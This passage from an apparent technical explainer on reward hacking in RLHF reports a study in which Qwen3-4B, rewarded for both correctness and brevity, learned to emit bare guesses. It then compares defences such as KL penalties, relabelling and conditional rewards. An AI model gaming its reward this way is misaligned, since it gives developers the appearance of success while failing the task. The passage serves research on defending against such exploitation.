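Combining the verdicts is trickier for comparisons than for scores. Taking the lowest score is a cautious choice with scalar models, but taking the lowest probability in a comparison can stop the game from being constant-sum. In the example, the lowest estimates are 40% for the padded answer and 20% for the plain one, which don't add up to 100%. A majority vote can create cycles, as it did for the three people in the first section. Averaging the probabilities preserves antisymmetry but can also create cycles.

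### Adding a second reward

Some developers combine rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. Combining rewards can create a new way to exploit the signal, even when both are accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length (tokens) |
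|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity were added together, the policy learned to write a bare guess, because being brief is easier than being right. Reducing the weight on brevity didn't help here. When no answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in brevity, and GRPO's scaling cancels out the brevity weight, so a brief answer gets the same advantage whether that weight is 0.5 or 0.01.

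The last row shows the paper's solution, which gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. With the paper's settings, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. This lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, and answers were 44% shorter.

The method needs one reward that developers can trust more than the others. To choose it, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. This test selected the correctness reward every time. It might work less well for a preference oracle that favors long answers, since long answers aren't unusual under the starting model. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, REINFORCE lengthened the policy's summaries while moving the policy less than P3O did. Li and colleagues didn't test preference oracles, and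 they caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward.

### Which defences change the verdict?

A KL penalty limits a genuine improvement as much as it limits padding with the same win rate. A defence can favour the improvement only by changing one of the two win rates or the reward attached to it, which requires information the original oracle didn't have.

| Defence | What it changes | What it misses | Signal in the main experiments |
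|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (RSPO) | How far the policy moves | It corrects no errors | Preference model, self-play |
| Evolving penalties | Reward for answers with known habits | Habits the language model doesn't notice | Scalar reward model |
| New labels | The oracle | Errors the labellers make | Scalar reward model |
| Adversarial examples | The oracle | Errors the models share | Scalar reward model |
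| Several oracles | The combined verdict | Errors the models share | Scalar reward models |
| P3O | The preference model, where data are thin | Errors the data support | Preference model, moving opponent |
| Conditional second reward | When the second reward counts | Errors in the trusted reward | Correctness check and artificial rewards |

Averaging over both display orders also changes the verdict, but only by removing the advantage of a position.

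The table's distinction is less clear in practice, because correcting an oracle has mostly delayed exploitation too. After the known errors are fixed, the policy can find others, as it did with the retrained counselling model. But the two kinds of defence can work together. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes better reward models and limits on policy updates as complementary, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that more robust reward models gave higher quality at the same KL divergence. A KL penalty can keep the policy close to familiar answers while people label the new ones, so it helps more if developers use that time to correct the oracle.
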